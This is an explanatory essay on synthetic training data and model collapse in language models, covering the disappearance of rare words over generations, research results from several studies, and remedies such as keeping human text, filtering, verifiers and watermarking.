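The two teams probably disagree about the best share in part because they measured different things. Loss on human text measures how well a model predicts what people write, while benchmarks mostly measure how well it answers questions, and pages rewritten as questions or tables are good practice for that. Niklaus and colleagues warn that data can match a test's format without being better in general. With SmolLM2's tables in the mix, their model scored 18.7 points higher than the DCLM model on a reading test,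 but lower (7.7 against 9.3) on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. A model trained only on tables made by another small model scored 6.1 on HellaSwag, and adding web pages raised the score to 7.4. Human pages seem to contribute something about ordinary life that is lost in rewriting.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) comes closest to testing the effect of wording alone. The developers continued training a partly trained model on 10 billion more tokens of human-written web pages, question-and-answer versions of the same pages, or a mixture of the two. The average scores were 0.440, 0.441 and 0.439, respectively. They chose the human-written text because the model trained on it did slightly better on knowledge and mathematics.

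NVIDIA's larger comparison, which *Physics of Language Models* (2026) cites, looks more favourable to rephrasing. Models with 8 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens averaged 60.1 with the high-quality part of Nemotron-CC, which includes rewritten text, against 57.0 with DCLM and 53.2 with FineWeb-Edu. However, the datasets' developers also filtered web pages differently, so the gap can't be attributed to rephrasing alone. Synthetic text may help mainly because it gives developers more text in useful formats, and less because a model words things better than people do.

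A more capable generator doesn't reliably produce better training text. Kang and colleagues found that a model with 70 billion parameters was no better at this than one with 8 billion. In tests by Niklaus and colleagues, training on maths problems from a 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma led to a score of 15.3, compared with 14.8 for the 27-billion version.

Accuracy also matters surprisingly little. Qwen 3 got 78.9% of its equations right, far more than SmolLM2, but models trained on SmolLM2's texts scored about 2 points higher across the four formats. Niklaus and colleagues credit SmolLM2's variety. Its 10,000 maths texts had 1,897 different openings, while Qwen 3's had 40. Variety can't explain everything, because Falcon 3, with only 476 openings, produced better training text than Gemma, with 1,857. SmolLM2's developers had also trained it specifically to rewrite text, which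 may have helped.

### Whether the developer is the author

People control so much of how this text is produced that it may seem odd to call it authorless. Unlike the scraped web, which nobody planned, a synthetic dataset can follow a plan down to the layout of each answer. With the tool that Greco and colleagues describe, a user defines every field, generates a few sample texts, reads them, and revises the instructions until the samples look right. The program then generates the full dataset, using filters to reject whatever departs from the plan. A developer's intention may therefore govern the text more closely than any single intention governs a collection of web pages. An encyclopaedia editor works in much the same way, commissioning articles, issuing a style guide and sending back poor drafts, and we give editors some credit for the result.

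But an encyclopaedia article also has a writer, who believes what it says and wants readers to know it. The developer of a synthetic dataset does the editor's job without such writers. The developer intends to produce a certain kind of text, and that intention is the same for all 1.35 billion texts in FinePhrase. In the notation above, the developers choose $c$ and $g$, but Paul Williams appears only in $s$. Niklaus and colleagues wanted maths problems. They weren't trying to tell anyone that Williams designed 2,000 buildings in Los Angeles, and a figure of 1,500 would have suited them just as well.

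Developers' responses to mistakes support this reply. Niklaus and colleagues found that over 40% of the equations in SmolLM2's text were wrong, but still chose SmolLM2 because models trained on its text scored higher. A textbook author who found that many errors in her equations would correct them. Their choice was sensible, since they wanted a better model and only a model would learn arithmetic from the texts. *Nemotron 3 Nano* gives another example, in which developers discovered after training had begun that their quality classifiers had given high scores to some uninformative translated pages, such as advertisements and everyday conversations. The developers had used the classifiers in place of their own judgement, and the scores for those pages were wrong. Sometimes a person doesn't even write the instructions, since Greco and colleagues designed their tool for AI agents as well as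 human users.

The objection is stronger where the developer's plan covers what a text claims. If a program checks every solution, the developer at least intends each answer to be correct, even without knowing what it will be. In documents about a model's character, the developer also chooses the message. A thousand stories about an assistant that admits its mistakes all make a point the developer wanted to make, even if nobody chose the names or the particular mistakes. The word "authorless" fits those details but describes the point poorly.

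A rough test is whether anyone could have said in advance what a text would claim, and would have stood by it. The developer could have done this for the main point of a character document, and Bates could have done it for most of what SmolLM2 wrote about Williams, because she had already said it. Nobody could have done it for a chapter on the Orioles' training fields written from an outline that lists a league as one of the fields.

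## Why rare words and views disappear when models train on model output

Models trained on machine-written text will produce text that later models train on. Researchers call each round a generation. Over many generations, rare words, facts and views disappear, and some would disappear even if every model learned its corpus perfectly.

### Loss by chance

Suppose a model has learned the frequencies in its corpus exactly, and a program draws $M$ tokens from it independently. The chance that a word with frequency $p$ never comes up is

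$$(1-p)^M \approx e^{-pM}$$

A word with a frequency of one in a million appears once in a million tokens on average, but there is a 37% chance that it won't appear at all. If the next model trains only on those tokens and gives no probability to words that don't appear in them, the word is permanently lost.

The same arithmetic applies to views. If 1 document in 10,000 expresses a certain view, a sample of 50,000 documents should contain about five of them, and the chance that it contains none is only 0.7%. But the view can also be lost in any later generation, and the risk grows if the number of documents expressing it falls. If the sample happens to contain only two, the chance of losing the view in the next generation is 14%. When each generation trains only on 50,000 documents written by the model before it, the chance that the view has disappeared is about 4% after two generations,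 21% after five and 42% after ten.

Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, works out the general case. In each generation a program replaces a share $\alpha$ of the corpus with text from the current model, using a batch of $M$ new tokens. If $\mu_t$ is a rare word's share of the corpus at generation $t$, and $K_t$ is the number of times it comes up in the new batch, then

$$\mu_{t+1} = (1-\alpha)\mu_t + \alpha\frac{K_t}{M}, \qquad K_t \sim \text{Bin}(M, \mu_t)$$

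The first part of his Theorem 1 gives the average and the variance of the next share:

$$\mathbb{E}[\mu_{t+1} \mid \mu_t] = \mu_t, \qquad \text{Var}(\mu_{t+1} \mid \mu_t) = \frac{\alpha^2\mu_t(1-\mu_t)}{M}$$

A word's expected share stays the same from one generation to the next, so rare words have no built-in tendency to decline. But chance variations accumulate, and a word whose share reaches zero cannot return. With full replacement ($\alpha = 1$), this is the Wright–Fisher model from genetics, in which a gene variant that doesn't affect survival can still vanish from a small population because the animals that carry it happen to leave few offspring.

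Riis also shows that a word filling $k$ of the corpus's $M$ places eventually disappears with probability $1 - k/M$, and otherwise fills the whole corpus. Keeping a random part of the current text each time slows this down but doesn't change these probabilities.

Total collapse, where only one outcome is left, can take a very long time. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that the number of generations it takes grows in proportion to the amount of data. With roughly one quadrillion tokens of public text, as they assume, people could train trillions of models before noticing the start of a total collapse.

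Large corpora also protect moderately rare words from disappearing by chance. A word with a frequency of one in a million would occur about 17 million times in the 17 trillion tokens used to train Trinity Large, too often for chance to plausibly remove it. Chance mainly threatens things that occur only a few times in a whole corpus, such as the history of one village or an unusual reading of an old law.

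### Why the spread of a bell curve shrinks

Chance can also narrow a range of opinions. Suppose reviewers' attitudes to a kettle follow a bell curve, or Gaussian distribution. In each generation, a program estimates the mean and variance of the attitudes in $M$ reviews, then draws $M$ new reviews from the fitted curve for the next generation. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues prove in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024) that the fitted variance shrinks to zero with probability 1.

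This may be surprising, because the standard estimate of the variance is correct on average. The explanation is that the errors multiply from one generation to the next:

$$\sigma^2_{n+1} = \sigma^2_n \cdot \frac{\chi^2_{M-1}}{M-1}$$

The fraction is a random number with an average of 1. Multiplying the variance by a new fraction each generation still shrinks it eventually in nearly every run, while a few runs with a very large variance keep the average across runs up. For example, if the fraction were always either 1.5 or 0.5, with equal chances, one of each would multiply the variance by $1.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75$. With 100 samples the variance typically halves in about 70 generations, and with 10,000 samples in about 7,000.

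The fitted mean wanders too. Shumailov and colleagues also prove that the expected distance between the fitted curve and the original grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues observe that the wandering mean causes that growth, not the vanishing tails. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) offers a good reason to care more about the variance. It argues that developers train one chain of models and never average over many, so what matters is what almost certainly happens to a single chain, which is that its diversity vanishes.

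These proofs assume that each model trains only on the output of the model just before it. The original article misprinted this condition, and Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues corrected it in *Author Correction* (2025). Ott's *Context Collapse* (2025) proves that, in the Gaussian case, collapse is almost certain unless the data grow fast enough or developers retain the old data.

### Errors that more data cannot cure

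Shumailov and colleagues distinguish three sources of error. The error in all the examples so far comes from finite sampling, and it disappears as the sample grows.

A model may also be too simple for its data. If half the reviewers love a kettle and half hate it, a single bell curve fitted to their ratings will peak at indifference, which nobody feels. More data won't correct this error. But if there are no other errors, it occurs only in the first generation, because later models train on data drawn from a single bell curve, which they can fit perfectly.

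Training also introduces error. The method that adjusts the weights and the choice of loss both favour some solutions over others, even with unlimited data and a model that could represent the right answer. The three errors can offset each other or add up. A more capable model might represent rare content better, but it might also reproduce chance patterns in its sample more closely. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) cites several studies in which larger models or larger datasets made collapse worse.

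Sampling at a low temperature also biases text against rare words, and as Xie and Hu (2026) point out in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, the resulting text becomes the next training set. Suppose that a program samples at a temperature of 0.9 from the toy model that continues "So long and thanks for", that the next model learns the resulting frequencies perfectly, and that the process repeats. The probability of "that" falls from 8% to 3% after five generations and 0.5% after ten, while "all" rises from 44% to 67%.

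That loss isn't due to chance, since it would be the same with a trillion samples. It affects every improbable word, even those that occur millions of times, so for corpora of today's size it is probably a bigger threat than chance. Kang and colleagues rephrased their web pages at a temperature of 0.7, which is lower than in this example.

### Phrases go before words

Riis tested his theory on trigram models, which predict each word from the two words before it. They are far simpler than modern language models, but a researcher can inspect every probability in them. If a pair of words never appeared in the training data, the model "backs off" and predicts from the second word alone. If that word never appeared either, the model uses overall word frequencies.

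A trigram model trained on the kettle review will continue "lid leaks" with "after". Suppose the next batch of generated text happens not to contain "lid leaks". A later model trained on that batch may still have both words in its vocabulary, but when it reaches "lid leaks" it can predict the next word only from "leaks", which occurs mostly in stories about plumbing and politics. It may write "to the press", which keeps the sentence fluent but loses the detail specific to the review. Common phrases become more frequent each time this happens, because they supply the continuations when rarer ones are missing.

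Riis trained trigram models on the works of three authors and replaced the entire text with generated text 12 times. About half of the vocabulary disappeared, and far more of the three-word sequences:

| Original text | Words that survived | Three-word sequences that survived |
|---|---|---|
| Arthur Conan Doyle | 47.3% | 21.1% |
| Jane Austen | 44.9% | 16.9% |
| Charles Darwin | 40.8% | 16.5% |

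A three-word sequence is more easily lost than a single word because all three words have to survive and then appear again in the same order. Some of what disappears is not worth keeping. When Riis added rare spelling variants to Austen's text, the same process removed many of them, along with some of her own rare words.

Modern language models don't back off in this way, and Riis does not claim that they behave like trigram models. They give every token in their vocabulary at least a tiny probability, so no word becomes strictly impossible, and they can write phrases that weren't in their training data. His Theorem 3 connects his argument to these models. Let $q$ be the next-token probabilities in the public record, which is all text published by people and programs. A model trained to minimise cross-entropy loss on that record will recover $q$ if it can represent $q$, and otherwise the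 closest approximation it can represent.

Because of the way the loss works, later models do not repair the damage. If generated text has reduced the share of "that" from 8% to 3%, the next model learns 3%, and nothing in the text shows that the share used to be higher. In Riis's tests, a trigram model and a small neural network moved towards the same probabilities when trained on the same text. The theorem holds regardless of what shaped the record, so it also covers people's choices about which texts to publish.

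### The 2024 experiment with a small language model

Shumailov and colleagues also ran the best-known experiment on model collapse in language. They used OPT-125m, a Meta model with only 125 million parameters, and wikitext2, a small collection of Wikipedia text. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the loss. Training on the real text lowered the model's perplexity on wikitext2 from 115 to 34. A perplexity of 34 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 34 equally likely tokens.

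To produce each new training set, the researchers cut the original text into blocks of 64 tokens and had the latest model write the next 64 tokens after each block. They then trained the next model on these continuations. In one version, they kept none of the original text and trained for five passes through the data. In the other, they also trained every generation on a random 10% of the original text, for ten passes.

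Keeping 10% of the original data led to "only minor degradation of performance". Without any of it, the models lost "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which could mean that perplexity rose from 20 to 28 or that it rose by 20 to 28 points. The first reading, a 40% increase, fits better with the curves in a 2023 version of the paper. Schaeffer and colleagues examined those curves and describe an initial rise, then a plateau between 12.5% and 50% above the first model's perplexity.

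The text samples look worse than the scores. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with muddled sentences about Revival architecture. The fifth-generation model listed languages, from English to Kyrgyz, and the ninth-generation model wrote about jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. Penalizing repeated phrases made things worse and doubled the perplexity.

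Later models produced more text to which the first model assigned high probability, as one would expect if rare content was disappearing. They also produced some text that the first model would almost never have written. So in the tail of the distribution, errors replaced some of the rare things that people had written.

The researchers generated the text with beam search, which keeps several candidate continuations (five here) and looks for the most probable one overall. This avoids improbable words much more strongly than ordinary sampling, which draws tokens at random, so the results don't measure loss by chance. The loop also differs from the way developers now use synthetic text, since most training sets still contain a great deal of human writing. The experiment shows that a small model can deteriorate within ten generations under these conditions, but not how fast a large one would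 deteriorate in practice.

### When the samples are not independent

The formula $(1-p)^M$ assumes independent draws. Liu and Han (2026), in *Break Step*, found that a simple choice of software settings can violate that assumption and cause very fast collapse.

Sampling programs get their random numbers from a generator that always produces the same sequence when it starts from the same number, called the seed. At each step, the popular program vLLM assigns a random number to every token and picks the token with the highest ratio of probability to random number. If a developer sets one seed for a batch of prompts, all the prompts get the same random numbers, so a token that gets a very small number at the twentieth step will tend to be picked at that step in many unrelated texts.

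Liu and Han had the model StableLM-2-1.6B continue 4,200 openings of Wikipedia paragraphs. They kept 2,100 of the continuations, trained a fresh copy of the original model on them, and repeated this for three generations. When they used the same random seed for every text in every generation, the share of unique four-word sequences fell from 0.98 to 0.15, and one phrase ended up in every text. When all texts in a generation shared a seed, but each generation had a new one, the share was still about 0.95. It stayed above 0.99 when each text had its own seed.

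The fast collapse happens only when texts share a random seed and that seed is reused in each generation. Training makes the tokens those random numbers favor more probable, so when the same numbers are used again, those tokens are selected by a wider margin. After three generations the model has learned the phrase. When Liu and Han then gave every text its own seed, the phrase still appeared in 46% of them.

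A shared seed is risky even if it changes every time. In Liu and Han's simplified mathematical model, sharing a seed makes the chance variation in a rare token's frequency about a thousand times larger than with 2,100 independent texts, so the whole batch is about as informative about that token as two independent texts. A developer who relies on a large batch to protect rare content may therefore have a much smaller effective sample than the number of texts suggests.

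Seven of the eight models that Liu and Han tested lost variety quickly when the seed repeated but kept it when the seeds were independent. Even with independent seeds, five of the eight drifted slowly, and after three generations their perplexity was between a third higher and about twice as high as at the start. The other three became incoherent. By the third generation, 93% of the texts from one of them, Granite-3.3-2B, contained long runs of symbols, yet it scored almost perfectly for unique sequences because the nonsense differed from text to text.

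Some published cases of rapid collapse may be partly due to this fault. In data released from an experiment with Google's Gemma-2-27B, Liu and Han found that three-quarters of the texts in one round appeared 54 to 60 times each, roughly what they would expect if 64 prompts shared a random seed. The fault can't explain the OPT-125m results, because beam search draws no random numbers. It may also matter little at the settings many developers use, since the effect did not appear at a temperature of 0.7. Liu and Han ran most of their tests only once, on models with 1 to 4 billion parameters.

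### Training on other models' output

In most of these experiments a model learns from its own earlier output, but the web contains text from many models. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively* (Vu, Reeves and Wenger, 2025) examines models that learn from each other's output.

The researchers trained three copies of OPT-350m, another small Meta model, on separate private datasets of science questions, school mathematics and school science. In each of 15 generations the models completed prompts from their own datasets, and the completions went into a common pool. Each model then trained on 12,500 texts drawn in varying proportions from its private data, a collection of books and the pool.

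Without the pool, a model had a loss of about 3 on another model's subject, compared with about 2 for the specialist. When half of the training text came from the pool, that loss fell to about 2. The models had learned something from each other that their own data lacked, but they had also become more alike. In a simplified mathematical version, Vu and colleagues show that information from each private dataset gradually spreads to all the models, and that the models' errors keep growing if they train only on the pool.

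Training on other models' output can spread rare content or make views rarer. A fact that occurs in only one developer's corpus can reach other models through published text, so one sample that happens to omit it no longer means it is lost. But a view that was common in one model and rare in the rest may become rare everywhere. The experiment measured only how well the models did on each subject, and two models can be equally good at mathematics while differing in style or opinion. Some of the benefit may have come from people, because the prompts were questions from human-written datasets.

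### Which kinds of collapse are a real risk

Researchers use "model collapse" to mean different things. Schaeffer and colleagues reviewed 28 papers by hand and found eight definitions, and some papers switch between them. Shumailov and colleagues, for instance, define early collapse as a loss of information about the tails of the data distribution and late collapse as convergence to something that barely resembles the original data. The plateau in their OPT-125m experiment fits neither definition, though the new errors count as collapse under another one.

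Whether a model has collapsed can depend on how collapse is defined. Alemohammad and colleagues trained an image model on a growing mixture of real and generated pictures, and its error score doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. They called this collapse because the score had become worse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues looked at the same graph and concluded that the model had avoided collapse, since its score had stopped getting worse.

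Here are the eight definitions with an assessment of each for pretraining on a mixture of human and machine-written text:

| What researchers call collapse | Risk outside an artificial loop |
|---|---|
| Loss on human text rises catastrophically | Unlikely |
| Loss on human text keeps growing without limit | Unlikely |
| Variety shrinks towards zero | Very unlikely on any practical timescale |
| Loss on human text rises at all | Depends on the mixture |
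| Extra data improve models at a different rate than before | Possible, size unknown |
| Distinct groups in the data vanish or blur together | Likely to some extent |
| Rare content disappears | Likely, amount unknown |
| Models produce things the original data would not contain | Already happens |

Most of these assessments follow Schaeffer and colleagues. They mainly argue that the worst results come from experiments in which each model trains only on the previous model's output, whereas in reality existing web text remains available after a model is trained. Schaeffer also co-wrote some of the research on accumulating data that this argument relies on, but the point about the web is hard to dispute.

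They do not forecast small rises in loss or invented content. The assessment of small rises is based on results from Kang and colleagues. SmolLM2's versions of the Williams story show that invented content can appear in a single round.

The artificial loop may be more realistic for some subjects than for the web as a whole. If a shop's script posts thousands of model-written reviews of a kettle that only three people have reviewed, nearly everything a later model can learn about that kettle will come from other models. The loop may also be more realistic for post-training, which developers sometimes do mostly with synthetic examples. Schaeffer and colleagues limit their forecast to pretraining.

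The loss of rare content is the most serious of the likely risks, partly because it can go unnoticed in the usual measurements. Suppose that 1,000 words each have a frequency of one in a million, and the probabilities a model assigns them fall to a thousandth of what they were. The model's average loss rises by less than 0.007, and its perplexity by less than 1%. A developer could easily overlook a change that small, or more than offset it with improvements elsewhere. Measuring the model's loss on rare content separately would reveal the problem, but the developer would need human-written text that still contains that content.

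## What slows or stops the loss

In the experiments with the worst collapse, each model trains only on the previous model's output. Developers can avoid this setup by keeping human text in the training data. They can also change how a model trains on machine-written text, choose which texts it trains on, or try to find and remove the machine-written ones. Each remedy depends on conditions that are easy to overlook.

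### Keeping the old text

Suppose 100 people rate a new kettle and a program estimates the average rating. The program then generates 100 new ratings around its estimate, and another program estimates the average. Let $v$ be the variance of the error in an average of 100 ratings. If the new ratings replace the old ones, every generation adds a new error, and the variance of the estimate's error after $n$ generations is $nv$.

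If the new ratings join the old ones, the latest batch makes up only $1/n$ of the pile. Its error moves the average by $1/n$ as much and adds only $v/n^2$ to the variance:

$$\text{replacement: } nv \qquad\qquad \text{accumulation: } v\left(1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots + \frac{1}{n^2}\right) < 1.65\,v$$

After 100 generations the variance is $100v$ if each generation's data replaces the earlier data, and about $1.63v$ if the data accumulates. Linear regression, which fits a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions, shows the same contrast. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) proved in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that its error grows without limit under replacement and stays bounded under accumulation.

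Under accumulation, the training set grows with each generation, which eventually costs too much. Kazdan and colleagues therefore studied a fixed training budget, where the data keeps accumulating but each model trains on a sample of constant size. Their models still got worse, but more slowly than under replacement. In the kettle example, if each program reads only 100 ratings drawn at random from the accumulated data, the variance levels off at about $2.9v$. By the hundredth generation, only about one of those 100 ratings comes from a person.

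A bounded error can still be a poor result. The first program had a variance of $v$ with 100 human ratings, and the hundredth has a higher variance even with 10,000 ratings. If people had supplied all 10,000, the variance would be $v/100$, over 160 times smaller than the hundredth program's. The generated ratings contain no information about the kettle beyond what was in the first 100, so at best they do little harm. Rephrased web pages differ because each source text can add something a person knew.

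### When 1% is too much

A result called strong model collapse seems to contradict all this. Dohmatob and colleagues showed that even a small share of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. *ForTIFAI* (Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2025) cites the result for shares as low as 1%.

Suppose that 10% of kettles leak and human reviewers report this accurately, while 30% of machine-written reviews mention a leak. If machines write 1% of the reviews, 10.2% of all reviews will mention a leak. Collecting more reviews reduces the chance error in the estimated leak rate, but it never removes the extra 0.2 percentage points. At about 23,000 reviews, the typical chance error has also fallen to 0.2 points, and more reviews from the same mixture help very little. If machines write a quarter of the reviews, the estimate is 5 points too high, and the typical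 chance error falls to 5 points at about 51 reviews.

The two results differ because they rest on different assumptions about error. In the accumulation example, the programs' errors are random and partly cancel out across batches. In the leak example, the errors in every batch of machine-written reviews go in the same direction, so adding batches doesn't help. Real machine-written text has both kinds of error. Sampling at a low temperature, for instance, produces the second kind, because it makes rare words rarer every time.

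The results also answer different questions. Gerstgrasser and colleagues asked whether models get worse over the generations, while Dohmatob and colleagues asked whether more data keeps making them better. A model can avoid steady decline and still stop improving as data is added. That limit may not matter much, because the difference in performance may be too small for most users to care about.

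### How much human text is enough

Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Model Collapse*, tried to calculate a ratio of human to machine-written data that guarantees stability. In their model, the corpus accumulates both kinds, with $\mu$ human texts for every machine-written one. Let $\theta$ be the current word frequencies, $\theta_0$ the frequencies in human text, and $\tau(\theta)$ the frequencies in text sampled from the model at its temperature setting. Leaving out training error, the frequencies change according to

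$$\dot{\theta} = \tau(\theta) - \theta + \mu(\theta_0 - \theta)$$

The first two terms describe how the model's own output shifts the frequencies, and the last describes the shift back towards human usage. The frequencies stop changing when the two shifts balance.

For the toy model that continues "So long and thanks for", sampled at a temperature of 0.9, I get these long-run shares for "that", which starts at 8%:

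| Human text for each machine-written text | Long-run share of "that" |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| One-tenth | 2.0% |
| One | 6.9% |
| Ten | 7.9% |

Even a little human text keeps the word from disappearing, but preserving most of its share takes about as much human text as machine-written text.

The guarantee that Marchi and colleagues prove requires far more human text. If $\delta$ is the frequency of the rarest word in human text and $T$ is the temperature, $\mu$ must be at least roughly $2/(T\delta^2)$. That is about 350 human texts for each machine-written one in the toy model, and over two trillion for a vocabulary that includes a word with a frequency of one in a million. No developer could meet that condition, but the table suggests that developers don't need to. The theorem gives a ratio that is sufficient, but a much lower one may also work.

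Their criticism of an earlier bound is more useful. That bound used Euclidean distance to compare two sets of word frequencies. If two corpora have no words in common and each uses half of a 50,000-word vocabulary evenly, the Euclidean distance between them is less than 0.01. A guarantee that a model stays "close" to human text by this measure could therefore hold even if the model shared no words with that text. Marchi and colleagues instead use the Fisher–Rao distance, which is at its maximum for such a pair.

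King's College London's *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026) reports that a single data point from the outside world might prevent collapse in all cases. Live Science's *How can we prevent AI models from cannibalizing themselves* adds that this would hold even if models generated all the other data, and that the study appeared in *Physical Review Letters*.

In this claim, "collapse" means that a model stops giving accurate results and produces gibberish. Preventing that is a much weaker aim than preserving rare content. One genuine kettle review might keep a chain of models from degenerating completely, but it can't preserve the history of a village it doesn't mention.

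### Changing how the model trains

Some of the loss comes from avoidable details of training. In *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) had Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, answer 3,000 trivia questions and then train on its own answers, for five rounds. Its accuracy on a separate multiple-choice test hardly changed, from 57.3% to 56.7%. But the entropy of its answers, a measure of how uncertain it was about each token, fell by 60% over the first four rounds. Accuracy also fell, from 86.7% to 80.0%, on the 20% of test questions where the model was most confident.

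In theory this didn't have to happen. The adjustment that training makes to a model's weights follows the gradient of the log-probability of each training text. If the texts $y$ are exact samples from the model's own distribution $p$, the average gradient is

$$\sum_y p(y)\,\nabla \log p(y) = \nabla \sum_y p(y) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

because the probabilities always add up to 1. Training on exact samples therefore has no built-in tendency to make the model more certain, just as the expected share of a rare word stays constant in Riis's model of chance loss.

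The experiment departed from this ideal in two ways. It trained on each answer twice, which pulled the model towards that particular answer. It also used top-p sampling, which drops the least likely tokens once the others add up to a set probability, here 95%. This left only one possible token at 73% of the steps at first, and at 90% after five rounds. When the researchers trained on each answer once and switched top-p off, entropy stayed flat, though they ran that version only once. A developer can easily make both changes for text generated in-house, but someone else chose the sampling settings for text from the web.

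In a 2026 study in *npj Artificial Intelligence*, Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues propose a remedy that doesn't require control over how the text was produced. They observe that a model gives unusually high probabilities to the tokens in its own output, so they change the loss to ignore any token to which the model already gives a probability above a threshold, such as 0.9. For example, training would ignore "month" if the model gave it a probability of 0.93 after "The lid leaks after a", but would still use "lid" if the model gave it 0.04 after "The".

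They tested this on small Llama and Gemma models in six stages. At each stage, the latest model regenerated all the earlier text and they added an equal-sized batch of new human text, so the human share fell from 100% to about a sixth. This is harsher than the real web, where old human pages survive. They report that with the changed loss function, models could train on 2.3 times as much synthetic data before collapse began.

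The method delays collapse, but its effect depends on the threshold. In a test with a bell curve, the spread shrank much more slowly at a threshold of 0.85, but could grow without limit at 0.80. When Sumit and colleagues tried the method with Qwen3-1.7B, the model's confidence stayed in line with its accuracy, but the model got no better at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones.

They also found that human data made the model underconfident. Replacing half of the model's answers with the datasets' reference answers, a standard defence against collapse, left its average confidence 19 percentage points below its accuracy, while ordinary self-training had left it about 5 points above. Rescaling the model's scores corrected most of the error.

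### Publishing by a standard

People and programs decide which model outputs to publish, so the outputs that reach the web are not a random sample. Riis's Theorem 2 describes how those decisions affect a corpus in the long run.

Riis calls a corpus shallow if a model with a short memory, such as a trigram model, could reproduce all its patterns, including the longer ones. English is not shallow, because a word can depend on one further back. In "neither the lid nor the handle", for example, "nor" depends on "neither". A trigram model predicts each word from only the previous two, so after "the lid" it may well continue with "and".

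His theorem concerns programs that can look several words ahead before choosing the next one. In the first case, which he calls descriptive publication, they publish whatever they generate. Any corpus that remains stable under this rule is shallow. Links between distant words, such as "neither" and "nor", weaken until they disappear, and looking ahead then gives the programs no advantage because the text has no long patterns left to find.

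In the second case, normative publication, texts are more likely to appear if they meet a standard of correctness, quality or novelty. The corpus can then settle into a stable state that keeps its longer patterns. Riis measures what survives with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which reflects how badly one probability distribution predicts another. Here the two distributions are the patterns in the corpus and those a short-memory model would produce. The divergence is zero for a shallow corpus and stays above zero under a suitable standard. With $L$ words of lookahead and a vocabulary of $s$ words, it can't exceed $L \log_2 s$ bits, or about 4.6 bits for two words of lookahead and a vocabulary of five.

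The proof assumes that a "suitable" standard requires structure no short-memory model can produce. A website that rejects reviews with mismatched "neither" and "nor" has such a standard, at least for that pattern. A website that checks only whether each phrase sounds natural does not, and neither do web filters that count bullet points and look for closing punctuation. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that filtering for quality preserves depth in general. It also covers only simple models, and only standards that apply gradually rather than with a sharp cut-off.

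Filtering can make a model's output more repetitive, as it did in Riis's experiment with Conan Doyle's fiction. When he suppressed words that would soon lead the trigram model into phrases it had never seen, the model kept its full memory for longer but its text became less varied. Filters can also remove failures that a later model could learn from. A corpus of correct proofs is good for learning what a proof looks like, but failed attempts also help someone learning to find proofs.

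### Who does the checking

In practice, the standard is often a program or another model. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows theoretically that an external verifier, either a person or a better model, can prevent collapse because its judgements add information that the generating model lacks. According to Sumit and colleagues' summary of the result, the early gains level off or reverse unless the verifier is perfectly reliable. For example, a verifier that treats every report of a leaking kettle as false will reject an owner's true complaint along with the invented ones.

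Song, Cai and Zhao (2026), in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, compared outside checks with self-checks for computer code. In each round a model wrote programs, a filter selected 5,000, and the model trained on those. If $p(c)$ is the probability of writing program $c$ and $r(c)$ is the chance that the filter accepts it, the next model learns from

$$q(c) = \frac{p(c)\,r(c)}{\sum_{c'} p(c')\,r(c')}$$

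If the filter accepts every program equally often, $r$ cancels out and the filter has no effect. This can happen gradually when a model judges its own code, because its judging changes along with its writing. In the clearest case, a model that judged its own programs with a yes or no accepted more and more of them while their correctness fell.

The outside checks tested whether each program compiled, meaning that the computer could translate it into runnable form, and whether it met simple quality rules. These checks stayed equally strict as the model got worse, and the programs continued to compile. But a program that compiles can still charge the wrong price, and the checks didn't prevent such errors from spreading. The models ended up worse than they had started with every method tested, including no filter at all. None of these loops added new human-written code, so the experiment shows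 only that these particular checks can't replace it. Running each program and comparing its output with known answers would be a stronger test.

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) appear to reach the opposite conclusion in *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training*. They prove that a model can prevent collapse by filtering its outputs according to its own confidence, even if all the data are synthetic. But Sumit and colleagues point out that the original model does the scoring in that setting and stays fixed while later models train. Its standard therefore can't loosen as the later models change, even if they all began as the same model.

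Sumit and colleagues tried a simpler version in which the current model kept the half of its answers it was most confident about. Its average confidence ended 4.6 points too high, compared with almost no error when it trained on a random half. They ran this test only once and call the result a warning, but it is plausible because the model was selecting the answers that were already most typical of it.

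A developer can also train the filter. Han, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters*, treat each generation as a step in a random walk away from the truth. Without a filter, the walk stays near its starting point only if the sample size grows faster than the number of generations. Their filter picks samples that pull the estimate back, so the sample size can stay constant. They train it on examples labelled good or bad, and it compares its estimate with one made from the good examples alone. The information about the truth comes from those labels. Their results are for simple distributions such as the bell curve, where a good estimate is much easier to define than for a corpus.

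### Finding out where text came from

Developers who want more human text need a way to recognise it. The safest source is an archive captured before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. The capture date matters because a page dated 2021 could have been rewritten by a chatbot if it was archived later. These archives are finite and become more out of date every year. They can't include reviews of products released in 2025 or words people began to use in 2026.

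Watermarks could help with newer text. In a common scheme, the sampling program uses the preceding word to divide the vocabulary into two random halves and slightly favours one. Readers don't notice, but anyone who knows the rule can count how often words from the favoured half appear. In 200 words of ordinary text, the count should be about 100, typically varying by 7, so 140 would be strong evidence of a watermark. Xie and Hu cite research that used watermarks to filter out synthetic data and so prevent models from deteriorating.

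Watermarking works only if companies use it, and Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues note that it is not widely adopted. Anyone who runs an open model can leave the watermark out, and rewording the text weakens the watermark. The absence of a watermark is therefore poor evidence that a person wrote something.

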